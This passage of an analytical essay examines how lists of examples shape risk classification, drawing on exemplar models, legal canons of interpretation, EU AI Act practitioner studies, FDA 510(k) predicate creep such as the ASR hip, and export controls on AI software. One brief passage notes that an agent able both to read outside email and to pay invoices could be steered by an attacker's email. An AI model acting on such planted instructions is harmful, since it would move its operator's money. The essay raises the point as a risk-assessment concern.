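Changing the example alone produces 36 points of the 60-point rise, and changing the weights alone produces 16. The other 8 appear only when both change, because a close match in tool reach helps more once the assessor is looking at tools. If those 8 points are split equally between the two changes, the example accounts for about 40 points and the weights for about 20.

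Better attention is not enough, because an assessor who looks at tools will find the new agent unlike all four original examples. Its total similarity to them falls from 1.21 to 0.48. The formula still has to divide 100% between the tiers, and the low-tier examples remain the nearest. A real assessor could say that nothing fits and ask for help, but the formula has no such option.

More examples of the same kind would achieve little. Adding a second hiring screener instead of the infrastructure agent would raise the chance only from 15% to 20% if the assessor still ignored tools.

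The percentages depend heavily on c. With c at 1, the combined change moves the chance from 39% to 61%, and with c at 10, from 1% to 97%. The chance rises in each case, but 15% and 75% are not estimates of how often real assessors get it wrong.

The added example can also push harmless systems into the high tier. For a harmless calendar assistant at (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), which is fairly independent but can reach only a few things, the changes raise the chance of landing in the high tier from 13% to 42%. Adding a similar low-tier example, such as a travel planner at (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), would lower that chance to 29%, but it would also lower the dangerous agent's chance from 75% to 63%. In this model, an example draws all nearby systems towards its own tier, including those that belong in the other one. Paired examples like IMDA's may do better, because they change the weights as well as giving readers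 something to match.

### When people also have a rule

The formula assumes that people have only examples to go on, but tiering schemes supply rules too. Memories of particular examples can interfere with people's judgements even when they have a rule that works. In a thesis at McMaster University, Allen gave people an easy rule for sorting pictures of imaginary animals into two categories. The rule added up features and was sufficient to classify every animal. After some practice, people sorted new animals faster and more accurately when the most similar animal they had practised on belonged to the same category as the new one than when it belonged to the other.

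This is the closest laboratory parallel to an assessor who has both a rubric and some examples, but it is not very close. Allen's participants practised on pictures, whereas someone reading a scheme for the first time may see each example once, in a line of text. A compliance officer who has already approved forty chatbots is more like Allen's participants. If the effect carries over, that officer's past cases might matter more than anything printed in the scheme.

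Exemplar models also have critics within psychology. *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?* describes an experiment in which people learned two categories arranged as an inner and an outer circle. The researchers then tested participants on new items matched for similarity, to see whether they had learned the overall pattern or only the individual items. They present the work as a challenge to exemplar models and note that these models may do worse outside standard laboratory tasks. Choosing a risk tier is very different from those tasks, because the assessor has time, written reasons and perhaps a colleague who disagrees. Exemplar models are therefore best treated as a guess about which tier a hurried reader will favour.

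### How lawyers read lists

Lawyers call their rules of thumb for reading texts "canons". Under the canon of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words that accompany a list of specific things cover only things similar to those on the list.

Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, use *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) to illustrate how a list of examples can narrow the general term that follows it. A federal act made it a crime to transport a stolen car, truck, motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle" not designed to run on rails. The US Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an aeroplane, although an aeroplane could do more than anything on the list. On its own, "vehicle" might well include an aeroplane, but after a list of things that drive on roads it seemed to mean something narrower.

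*Expressio unius* is the canon that mentioning some things implies the exclusion of others. If a sign allows pets in a park on weekdays, most people will conclude that pets are not allowed at weekends.

Whether these canons move an AI agent up or down depends on which tier contains the list of examples. If a high tier covers "hiring screeners, credit scorers and other high-impact systems", a reader who follows *ejusdem generis* may take the last phrase to mean other systems that make decisions about people, which would exclude the cloud agent. But if a low tier covers "help bots, code completion tools and other assistants", the same canon keeps the cloud agent out of the low tier, because an assistant that controls a company's servers is not the same kind of thing as a help bot or a code completion tool.

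The *expressio unius* canon places an unlisted agent in whichever tier is the default. Under the EU's AI Act, most systems that match no entry fall into the large unregulated remainder, so the canon lowers their placement. It would raise their placement in a scheme that listed approved low-risk products and treated everything else as high-risk. Narrow examples can therefore raise or lower an agent's placement under either canon, and a drafter worried about dangerous agents should be most careful with the examples in the upper tiers.

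Readers also have to decide what the items on a list have in common. Ziemnick (2025), in *The Association Game*, compares this task to Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort sixteen words or phrases into four groups. In one puzzle, "bud", "mate", "pal" and "partner" looked like a group, but "bud" belonged with the beers and "pal" with words that follow "pay". Ziemnick wants judges to identify several possible themes and explain why they chose one, partly because an unexplained choice can look like a disguised policy preference.

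The high-tier examples in the worked case have the same problem. A hiring screener and a credit scorer both judge individuals, and both can seriously harm people who never chose to use them. The cloud agent can also cause such harm, but it doesn't judge individuals. An assessor who takes "judges individuals" as the theme in effect gives tool reach no weight.

### Do ordinary readers follow the canons?

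Tobia and colleagues tested whether people without training in the canons read rules this way. They recruited 4,500 people in the United States, of whom 4,430 passed the checks for the analysis. They randomly assigned each person to questions about laws, about a company's rules for its employees, or about abstract rules containing made-up words. The questions covered fourteen canons. The main analysis used only the first question each person answered, so that earlier questions could not influence the result. This left few answers to each question. For example, one question about company rules had only 64.

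To test *ejusdem generis*, they asked about a rule that mentions "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages". When the rule was a law, 70% of people thought it covered only alcoholic drinks. When it was a company rule, 62% thought so, which was too close to an even split to rule out chance. The abstract version of the survey left this question out because a list of made-up words has no common theme.

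The result for *expressio unius* was weaker. People read a rule that nobody may enter restaurants with dogs or cats, and that Jim had entered one with a pet rabbit. When the rule was a law, 52% thought it banned only dogs and cats. When it was a company rule, only 36% did, so most people extended it to animals it didn't mention. That is mildly reassuring for anyone writing an internal risk rubric, because it suggests that employees do not automatically treat a short list as complete. But a rabbit in a restaurant raises much the same worry as a cat, while an agent with cloud credentials raises a different worry from a credit scorer, so readers may be less willing to extend a rubric from the scorer to the agent.

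A small change of wording also seems to matter. Another question used the rule that the term "motor vehicle" shall include cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles. Lawyers normally presume that "include" leaves a list open, but people who saw the rule presented as a law tended to treat the list as complete. Tobia and colleagues also gave the legal questions to 122 law students at the start of a course on legislation. The students split on "include" but, unlike the general public, favoured *expressio unius*. Many readers may therefore treat a list that begins "high-risk agents include" as complete, even if the drafter meant it only to give examples.

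The survey does not measure how much a list of examples changes people's reading of a general word, because no group saw the word alone. Few people would be likely to exclude orange juice from "beverages" without a list, so the list of spirits probably explains most of the exclusions. It would be much harder to guess how people read less familiar words, such as "agent" or "high-impact", without examples.

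Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, asked whether explaining a canon to people changes how they read a text. Just over 1,500 people, chosen to represent US adults, read four ambiguous phrases, set either in a law or in an everyday situation. One group received no guidance. Another was told to give the words their ordinary meaning. A third received that instruction and a plain explanation of the relevant canon, with an illustration and a warning that the canon does not always hold.

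Chen also tested *noscitur a sociis*, under which a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, and the last antecedent rule, under which a qualifier at the end of a list applies only to the final item.

| Canon | What people had to decide | Effect of explaining the canon |
|---|---|---|
| *Expressio unius* | Whether a label that must state the ingredients of animal feed must also give percentages | Fewer people required percentages, in both settings |
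| *Ejusdem generis* | Whether "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware" includes paper napkins | More people included napkins, but only in the law and only against the ordinary-meaning group |
| *Noscitur a sociis* | Whether a small backpack is a suitable case or package for a pistol | None detected |
| Last antecedent rule | Whether "involving a minor" limits a whole list of sexual offences or only the last | None detected |

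The clearest effect was for *expressio unius*. When the label was a legal requirement, about 65% of people without guidance thought it had to include percentages, compared with 56% of those who had read about the canon. When the wording came from a manufacturer's instructions to a graphic designer, the figures were about 55% and 44%. Compared with the ordinary-meaning instruction, the canon made a 15-point difference in the manufacturer setting but no reliable difference in the legal one.

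The *ejusdem generis* result is odd. People given the explanation learned that specific items can narrow a general word, yet in the tax law the share of them who counted paper napkins as tableware was 12 points higher than in the ordinary-meaning group. As Chen observes, trays and dishes are reusable and paper napkins are not, so the canon arguably favoured excluding napkins, although they resemble dishes in other respects. Perhaps the explanation led people to look for a common theme, and some settled on "things you keep" while others settled on "things you put on a table".

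Many schemes include a note that their examples are only illustrative. Such a note is roughly the opposite of the *expressio unius* explanation, and Chen's figures suggest that a sentence or two of that kind can change some readers' minds, but not most. This is an extrapolation, since Chen did not test a note that a list is open-ended. Chen also warns against concluding from this evidence that any canon is useless, because each one appeared with a single phrase in two settings. Lawyers in a dispute also have more time and information than people answering a survey.

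### Practitioners and the AI Act

People who classify AI systems at work look for examples. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online tool that turns the AI Act's risk categories into a series of questions. They tried it with 78 practitioners at an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees. Users could open explanations of legal terms, see how the tool's designers had decided example cases, follow links to the Act or find an expert to contact.

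Eleven of the practitioners classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched. The projects included software that looks for fights in live video from trains and a chatbot that answers questions about cybersecurity. People were more confident when a system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development, as is the case for many AI agents. Several also misread the question about prohibited practices, considering how someone could misuse their system instead of its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this often led to misclassification. Since a "yes" to that question puts a system in the Act's highest category, these errors presumably placed systems too high.

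The other 67 used the tool alone while it recorded what they opened. Definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help. Only about 9% opened the expert's contact details, but the availability of an expert received the highest rating in a questionnaire afterwards. Clicks and ratings of usefulness evidently measure different things. Someone may open an example because it is helpful or because the question above it was unclear.

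Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, which they expect to make classification more accurate and consistent. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines have since begun to provide one. The study by Schnitzer and colleagues cannot confirm the expected benefit, because it measured which help people used and how confident they felt but did not systematically score their answers against correct classifications. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since a misleading example can raise it as easily as a good one.

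Everyone in the study also had access to the same examples, so it cannot show whether different ones would have led to different answers. Neither Tobia and colleagues nor Chen used AI risk tiers. An experiment based on the worked case could fill this gap by randomly assigning participants to four groups. Two groups would see only narrow products among the examples, and two would also see an infrastructure agent. Within each pair, one group would list every tool and credential the new agent has before choosing a tier. If the exemplar model is roughly right, the extra example and the list should each raise the share of people who choose the high tier, and the group with both should choose it most often.

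## Medical devices: clearance by comparison with earlier products

American medical device law provides a way to study what happens when a regulator relies on comparisons for decades, which laboratory studies of how an example affects a single judgement cannot show. Since 1976, companies have been able to put many new devices on the market by showing that they resemble earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes files that record which earlier devices each company compared its new device with.

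### Three classes and the 510(k) route

*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011), a review requested by the FDA, explains how the agency sorts devices into three classes. A device belongs in class I if general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and good manufacturing practice, are enough to keep it safe. It belongs in class II if these are not enough but regulators know enough to write special controls for it, such as a performance standard. It belongs in class III if neither kind of control would be enough and it sustains life, prevents damage to health or poses a potentially unreasonable risk. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the company to give the FDA scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

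A new device starts in class III by default, however simple it is. To move it to a lower class, a company can ask the FDA to reclassify it or use the route in section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under 510(k), the company names an earlier, legally marketed device, called a predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both devices must have the same intended use. The new one must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, the new device joins the predicate's class.

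The Institute of Medicine describes 510(k) as "technically a classification mechanism", and its predicates are among the clearest cases of examples serving as precedent. Because the default is the top class, a successful comparison can only lower a device's class, so a mistaken match leads to under-classification. A harmless device is over-classified when it is so new that nothing resembles it, but the FDA can move it to class II through a separate "de novo" review. The AI Act instead defaults to the lowest risk tier.

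A 510(k) clearance establishes that a device is as safe as its predicate, the earlier product it is compared with. This is reassuring only if somebody has evaluated the predicate. When the FDA classified the devices already on sale in 1976, its advisory panels considered the risks of each type but did not evaluate individual products. The Institute of Medicine found that companies commonly obtain clearance by comparison with devices that nobody has ever evaluated individually.

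### How small differences add up

Under the 1976 law, the FDA compared new devices with devices that were on the market before the law passed. In 1990, Congress also allowed comparisons with newer devices, including ones that had themselves been cleared through 510(k).

Suppose a regulator accepts any artificial hip whose ball is up to 10% wider than its predicate's. If every company has to compare its hip with the same original, no ball can be more than 10% wider than the original's. But if each company can compare its hip with the latest one, eight clearances can more than double the width (1.1⁸ is about 2.14) without any reviewer accepting an increase of more than 10%.

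Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) study this problem, which researchers call predicate creep, in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. They also describe split predicates, a quicker way to move far from earlier devices. A company cites several predicates and matches a different feature to each, so that every feature has a precedent even if the features have never been used together.

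Their main case is the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot whose arms take the place of a surgeon's hands. They traced its predicates through 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product codes, which group devices with the same use and technology. The older devices were mostly ordinary surgical tools, such as forceps, scissors and freezing probes. Companies combined the features of these well-understood tools into a new kind of machine, and the FDA could clear it without treating it as new.

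Product codes are only a rough measure of change, however. One of the 50 devices is a pair of electrical forceps filed under the code for a balloon syringe, and another is a system for positioning endoscopes filed under operating tables. A change of code along the chain may therefore reflect odd filing rather than a large technical change. An earlier study by Liebeskind and colleagues, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite, provides better evidence that the comparisons rested on little data. It traced the predecessors of surgical robots and found clinical data for only 19 clearances (7.3%) and no supporting data for 73 (27.9%).

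### The metal-on-metal hip

In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced a hip implant, the ASR XL, back through five decades of earlier devices. The ASR XL has a metal ball that turns in a metal cup. Surgeons had used metal-on-metal hips since the 1950s, according to *Devices Currently/Previously Available*, a document in the FDA's files, but the design became less popular after John Charnley introduced a low-friction alternative in the 1960s. By 1987, when the FDA placed metal-on-metal hips in class III, American surgeons had almost stopped using them.

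Devices in class III, the highest risk class, were supposed to need premarket approval. But a transitional rule let companies use 510(k), a review designed for lower classes, for any class III type that was on sale before the 1976 law and for new devices equivalent to it, until the FDA issued an order for that type. In 2001, an advisory panel recommended that metal-on-metal hips stay in class III because too little was known to write special controls. The FDA did not issue its order for them until February 2016, almost three decades after it had classified them.

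The modern chain began in August 1999, when the FDA cleared a hip implant called the Inter-Op Metasul. The company's submission, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its website as *Inter-Op Metasul Acetabular System*, named three predicates from before 1976 that American surgeons had largely abandoned: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturing had improved a good deal by the 1990s, which was a respectable reason to try again and test the new hip, but that improvement does not show whether the old ones were safe.

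In 2000, the FDA cleared a metal liner for the Pinnacle hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. According to Innolitics, the liner was only for balls 28 mm across. In August 2005, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR cup for use with balls of 39 to 55 mm. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists the Pinnacle liner as a predicate, along with a metal-on-metal hip from Wright Medical and the Ultima set of balls and connecting sleeves. DePuy argued that the devices had similar designs, materials and intended uses.

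The ASR cup was a single piece, whereas the Pinnacle liner locked into a separate shell, and the largest ASR ball was almost twice as wide as the Pinnacle's. But the Wright hip came in larger sizes, so DePuy could cite it as a precedent for a large ball. DePuy could also cite the Ultima as a precedent for a sleeve, because the FDA had cleared the Ultima's sleeve in 1997.

In 2008, DePuy added balls of 57 to 63 mm and cited seven predicates, including its own 2005 cup. The submission in Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System* contains no clinical data. DePuy described the change as "simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and concluded that the new parts raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. Over eight years, DePuy had gone from a 28 mm ball to a 63 mm one, and each submission had described a hip much like earlier ones.

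According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, Ardaugh and colleagues concluded that the ASR XL combined three characteristics from different predicates and went on sale without clinical testing because each predicate was considered safe. DePuy later had to recall it because it shed metal particles.

*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that surgeons worldwide implanted almost 100,000 ASR hips. That total includes a resurfacing version, which preserves more of the patient's thigh bone. In 2007, Australia's joint registry reported high rates of repeat surgery. In 2009, the registry for England and Wales reported that 7.5% of the resurfacing implants had needed replacing within three years, compared with a usual benchmark of about 1% a year. DePuy first advised surgeons to change their technique, then withdrew both versions worldwide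 in August 2010. DePuy has never accepted that the hip was defective.

Ball size does seem to have mattered. In FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, an analysis of more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips links more wear to a larger ball, the angle of the cup's coverage, wear at the joint between ball and stem, and heavy loading on the cup's rim. The failed parts had worn more than predicted by the laboratory tests submitted for clearance. The FDA warns that hips removed from patients may not represent hips in general, so the analysis cannot show how much of the failure was due to size.

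Premarket approval might have stopped the ASR. DePuy applied for it for the resurfacing version in July 2007, and in August 2009 the FDA refused to approve the device without significant additional data, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012). DePuy's president denied that the FDA had found a safety problem and said the company dropped the application for business reasons. Premarket approval evidently required evidence that clearance had not. But resurfacing is a different operation from a total hip replacement, and by 2009 the FDA could consult registry data that did not exist in 2005. Redberg herself, quoted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), says that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial.

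The hip is an awkward example of under-classification because the FDA had put it in the right class. Comparison with earlier products let companies avoid the duties that should have come with that class. An organisation could make the same mistake with a new AI agent by placing it in the top tier and then waiving the tests because a similar agent was already running.

### Surgical mesh: a late correction

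For surgical mesh, the class itself was too low. In pelvic organ prolapse, organs such as the bladder drop from their normal position and press into the vagina. Surgeons can repair this with the patient's own tissue or with a supporting mesh inserted through the vagina. Companies sold the mesh for this operation as a class II device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg list surgical mesh among the products whose problems researchers attribute partly to predicate creep.

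The dates in the table come from a timeline published by the FDA.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | The FDA warns of serious complications from mesh in prolapse and incontinence surgery |
| July 2011 | The FDA issues a further warning about prolapse mesh |
| September 2011 | An advisory panel discusses moving prolapse mesh to class III |
| January 2012 | The FDA orders manufacturers to study patients who have received mesh |
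| April 2014 | The FDA proposes class III and premarket approval |
| January 2016 | The FDA makes both changes final |
| July 2018 | Deadline for approval applications |
| April 2019 | The FDA rejects the last applications and stops sales |

More than seven years passed between the first warning and the mesh's move to the higher class, and another three passed before sales ended. The FDA needed two orders to make the change. *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016) moved the mesh from class II to class III, and *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016) required companies to apply for approval. Without the second order, prolapse mesh could have stayed on sale through 510(k) even in class III, as the hips did.

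The FDA did not move every mesh product to class III. The 2011 panel recommended that mesh for stress incontinence and for prolapse repairs through the abdomen stay in class II. Later evidence supports at least part of that decision. In 2024, the FDA found that small incontinence slings, which the panel had been unsure about, worked as well as traditional slings over 36 months, with similar complications. Moving all surgical mesh to class III would have been simpler, but it would have over-classified some useful products.

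The evidence on prolapse mesh is also more mixed than its withdrawal suggests. The manufacturers' final studies, which the FDA reviewed in 2021 and 2022, found that after 36 months mesh had similar results to repairs with the patient's own tissue. The FDA still considers the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, because mesh can wear through tissue, a risk that repairs without mesh don't carry. Its advisers had wanted mesh to work better than the alternative because of this added risk. Reclassification required the companies to show a benefit large enough to justify the risk, and they could not. The FDA did not need proof that most patients fared badly.

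### Recalls and their denominators

Hip implants and surgical mesh are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often clearance by comparison fails. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA considered the defect potentially life-threatening or likely to cause serious permanent harm. Of 113 such recalls, 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), according to the National Center for Health Research's *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*.

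That sounds damning, but 510(k) devices are also far more common than approved ones. Combining the recall figures with the Institute of Medicine's figures for how devices reach the market gives a different picture:

| Route to market | Share of devices entering the market | Share of the 113 serious recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 67% | 7% |
| 510(k) | About 33% | 71% |
| Premarket approval | 1% | 19% |

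Relative to their numbers, devices with premarket approval had roughly nine times as many serious recalls as 510(k) devices (19 ÷ 1, compared with 71 ÷ 33). The exact ratio is unreliable because the 1% is rounded and a device recalled in one year may have entered the market long before. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest devices, which can cause death in more ways when they fail, so the higher recall rate does not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. To compare the two routes fairly, researchers would need devices of similar risk that had gone through each.

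Zuckerman and colleagues judged that 12% of the recalled 510(k) devices, or about ten of the 80, should have gone through premarket approval because companies marketed them for risky or life-sustaining purposes. The other 70 or so may have been in a suitable class and failed for another reason, such as a manufacturing fault. Even if a device's class was far too low, the FDA can recall it for a minor problem or never recall it at all, so ten is a count of known cases, not an estimate of the total.

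An FDA spokeswoman responded that the 80 recalls should be "kept in perspective" as a small number, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. The number is small relative to the thousands of devices the FDA clears through 510(k) each year. Even at 2,000 clearances a year, 80 serious recalls would be 0.8% of the 10,000 devices cleared over the five years. However, the recall count leaves out harm that nobody reports or traces to the device, because a recall, as Maisel (2011) defines it in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, is an action to address a problem with a device that violates FDA law.

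UCSF explains that companies may also cite a device as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it, provided that the FDA did not order it off the market and no court found it misbranded. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate. Some of these citations are probably harmless, because a recall may concern one bad batch. But if the fault lies in the design, a new device can inherit it along with the lower risk class.

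### The case for keeping the route

The strongest practical argument for 510(k) is that it saves time. A company must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it sells a device. For the metal-on-metal hips, the FDA said it intended to review each approval application within 180 days, but most of the delay comes earlier, while the company gathers evidence. The panel on prolapse mesh wanted results after 36 months. If every modified forceps or scalpel needed a three-year trial, patients would wait years for small improvements, and the FDA would have less time for implants.

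The Institute of Medicine recognised the need for speed but still wanted to replace 510(k). It concluded that the route generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could change this while clearance depended on similarity to an earlier device. Yet it saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, partly because long use in hospitals gives some confidence in the older ones. It considered the available data on devices after sale too poor to be a useful guide to safety, and it could not tell whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation.

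These findings are compatible. If most new devices are minor variants of familiar ones, classifying them by comparison will usually give a good answer, even though the method cannot reliably identify exceptions. A low average failure rate would then reflect the devices' similarity to earlier products more than the method's reliability.

Courts provide some further protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient bring several state-law claims over a 510(k) device because the clearance had not imposed federal requirements specific to that device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked similar claims over a device with premarket approval. A company that uses the easier route may therefore face more lawsuits later. Wienroth and colleagues report that Johnson & Johnson offered a settlement worth an estimated $2.47 billion to about 8,000 people with ASR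 hips. Compensation of that size gives companies a reason to be careful, although patients receive it only after the operation.

### Software and the FDA's low-risk examples

For some software, the FDA uses examples to show what it will not regulate. On 6 January 2026, it revised two guidance documents, on general wellness products and on clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also consider it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

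The wellness guidance covers two groups of products that are easy to confuse. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains, some software functions fall outside the legal definition of a device, so the FDA's device rules do not apply to them. Other products are devices, but the FDA considers their risk low and chooses not to enforce the rules. Companies can sell products in either group without review, but the FDA can start enforcing the rules for the second group without a change in the law, so an example from that group is a weaker precedent than it looks.

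*(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (JD Supra, 2026) reports that the revised documents contain more discussion and more examples than before. It also warns that a low-risk product can still attract FDA oversight if its labelling, claims or functions suggest clinical decisions, urgent use, a disease or reliance on unvalidated data. For example, two companies might sell wristbands with identical hardware, one advertised as a guide to daily fitness and the other as able to warn users of heart disease. The second company is much more likely to need the FDA's permission.

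The list of warning signs includes functions as well as claims, so a company that copies the wording of a wellness example but sells something much more powerful may still face regulation. This safeguard works only if somebody checks what the product does, and a product that looks like a wellness example may never reach a reviewer.

The day after revising the guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes the week's changes as a significant shift. If more software now reaches users without review, the examples of low-risk software matter more, because a company may rely on them instead of asking the FDA.

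### From devices to AI agents

Predicate creep can happen wherever people habitually compare each version with the last one, as software teams do. Suppose a company approves a coding assistant that suggests lines of code. The next version can edit files, a later one can run tests in a terminal, and the one after that has credentials for the cloud account. Each time, the team requests approval for a small change to a tool that already has a tier. The stated use, helping staff write and fix programs, never changes, so a reviewer who checks only for the same intended use would find nothing wrong.

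Split predicates also have a close parallel in AI agents. A company might already have one agent that reads customers' emails and another that pays invoices, both with a good record. An agent that combines these functions can receive instructions from a stranger and also send money, so an attacker might steal from the company by email. Neither earlier agent could do both, but the combination looks safe if the reviewer considers one feature at a time.

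Stated use is also prominent in both fields. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* identifies the indications for use and the device description as critical parts of a 510(k) submission, much as intended purpose is central to the EU's high-risk rules. Stated use is a fairly good starting point for judging the risk of a hip implant, which can do little except replace a hip. A general-purpose agent can do many things that its provider never mentions, so its stated use reveals less about its risk.

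A device also has a fixed, documented design. Anyone can look up the diameter of the ASR's ball and see how it changed between 2000 and 2008. After premarket approval, a company needs the FDA's permission to change the device, its labelling or its manufacture. An agent may gain a new tool when an administrator changes a setting, and the form used to set its tier may not be updated. In ARC, the organisation that built the agent answers the questions itself, whereas a company seeking 510(k) clearance has to persuade an outside agency.

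These differences suggest that creep could be faster and harder to see with agents than with devices. However, an administrator can revoke an agent's credentials in minutes, while a patient with a failed hip implant needs another operation. Quick correction limits the damage from a wrong tier if the organisation notices the error in time and the agent has not already done something irreversible.

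Organisations could also adopt the fixed comparison that device law relaxed in 1990. They would compare each new version with the last one examined in full, and list every tool and permission added since. The coding assistant with cloud credentials would then be compared with the tool that only suggested code, and the difference would clearly be large.

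## Export controls: lists of named items and technical thresholds

The FDA puts a new medical device in the top class until its maker shows that it resembles an earlier one. American export controls instead put a product in the lowest class unless officials have already written an entry that describes it, so a gap in the list leaves products classified too low. Since 2013, officials have tried to write entries for hacking tools, image-analysis software, AI chips and AI models. Most of these attempts ran into problems, but for different reasons.

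### How the list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers commodities, software and technology (eCFR, *The Commerce Control List*). "Technology" here means know-how, such as blueprints or instructions.

An exporter compares its product with the entries, most of which have technical conditions such as a minimum speed or a particular function. If the product matches an entry, that entry and the destination country determine whether the exporter needs a licence. A product that matches no entry but is still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is classified as EAR99. Exporters can send most EAR99 products to most countries without a licence.

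An entry can describe software directly or cover any software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using another listed item, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Entries for technology cover only information "required" to reach the listed item's controlled performance. Both phrases tend to exclude things with many uses. A basic machine-learning algorithm could help someone build a listed weapon, but SIPRI expects that it would usually fail the "required" test because it is useful for so much else. General-purpose models are therefore harder to match to an entry, but that does not make them safer. SIPRI notes that models sold for a wide variety of uses can still end up in sensitive military systems.

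Catch-all controls are meant to fill such gaps by covering unlisted items based on their end use or end user, such as a nuclear weapons programme or an army under a United Nations arms embargo. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that American catch-alls already make it difficult to use US language models to help other countries develop weapons. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that particular exports now need a licence.

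A catch-all control works only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends. A company that sells an unlisted model to a firm it believes to be a retailer has no reason to apply for a licence. Officials may not notice the sale either. SIPRI points out that software transfers are much less visible to them than shipments of goods.

### Software for reading satellite images

In January 2020, BIS introduced what the law firm Akin Gump calls the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. ("Dual-use" items have both civilian and military uses.) BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial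 imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of data points in a coordinate system, like a laser scan of a street. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples;
2. standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples;
3. train the network to detect the object from the samples;
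4. find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the samples.

Because the software had to meet every condition, small differences in design could put a program outside the entry without making it less useful to an army looking for tanks. A program that did the same job from a command line, without a graphical interface, would fail the first condition. One that learned to recognise a tank from any angle without standardising its samples would fail the second. A program that met all four conditions would still fall outside the entry if it used another type of neural network, or if it was a general image-recognition toolkit rather than one specially designed for geospatial images.

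Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the entry also did not cover the technology needed to develop the software, or any commodities or services. An American company needed a licence to give the program's source code to most foreign employees in the United States, but not to give them the object code, the version that a computer runs. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* gave the lab's staff the same narrow reading of the entry. SiliconANGLE's *US restricts export of AI software used to analyze satellite images* (2020) called the scope "rather narrow, at least for now".

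The entry may be narrow because of how officials write such entries. According to Akin Gump, they generally come across an item when a company asks the government how to classify a particular product. If no existing entry fits but officials think the product too sensitive for the residual class, they can write a temporary entry for it. Akin Gump does not say whether the 2020 entry began this way, but the entry's four conditions read like one program's feature list. They include a graphical interface, which a rule written to control AI that finds military targets would probably not require.

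The entry's four conditions could exclude dangerous software, but its undefined terms could also bring in harmless software. BIS did not define "geospatial" or "rotational pattern", and Akin Gump wondered whether the entry might cover building security cameras or even a panoramic phone video. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the optics society SPIE, warned that the entry could cover software for ground-level mapping and self-driving cars, although BIS probably had aerial images in mind.

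The control was set to last one year, and BIS could extend it twice if the United States asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to adopt it too. The US government did ask, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had only limited discussions in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the control for the last time, to 6 January 2023. Keeping it longer would have required a senior official to find that this was in the national interest and BIS to publish the finding.

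The control appears to have lapsed. A June 2026 copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software becomes EAR99, the lowest class, and lists no amendment after January 2022. Unless another entry covers the software, it has been in that class since January 2023. The table still includes its description, so an exporter who reads the description but misses the date could apply for a licence they no longer need.

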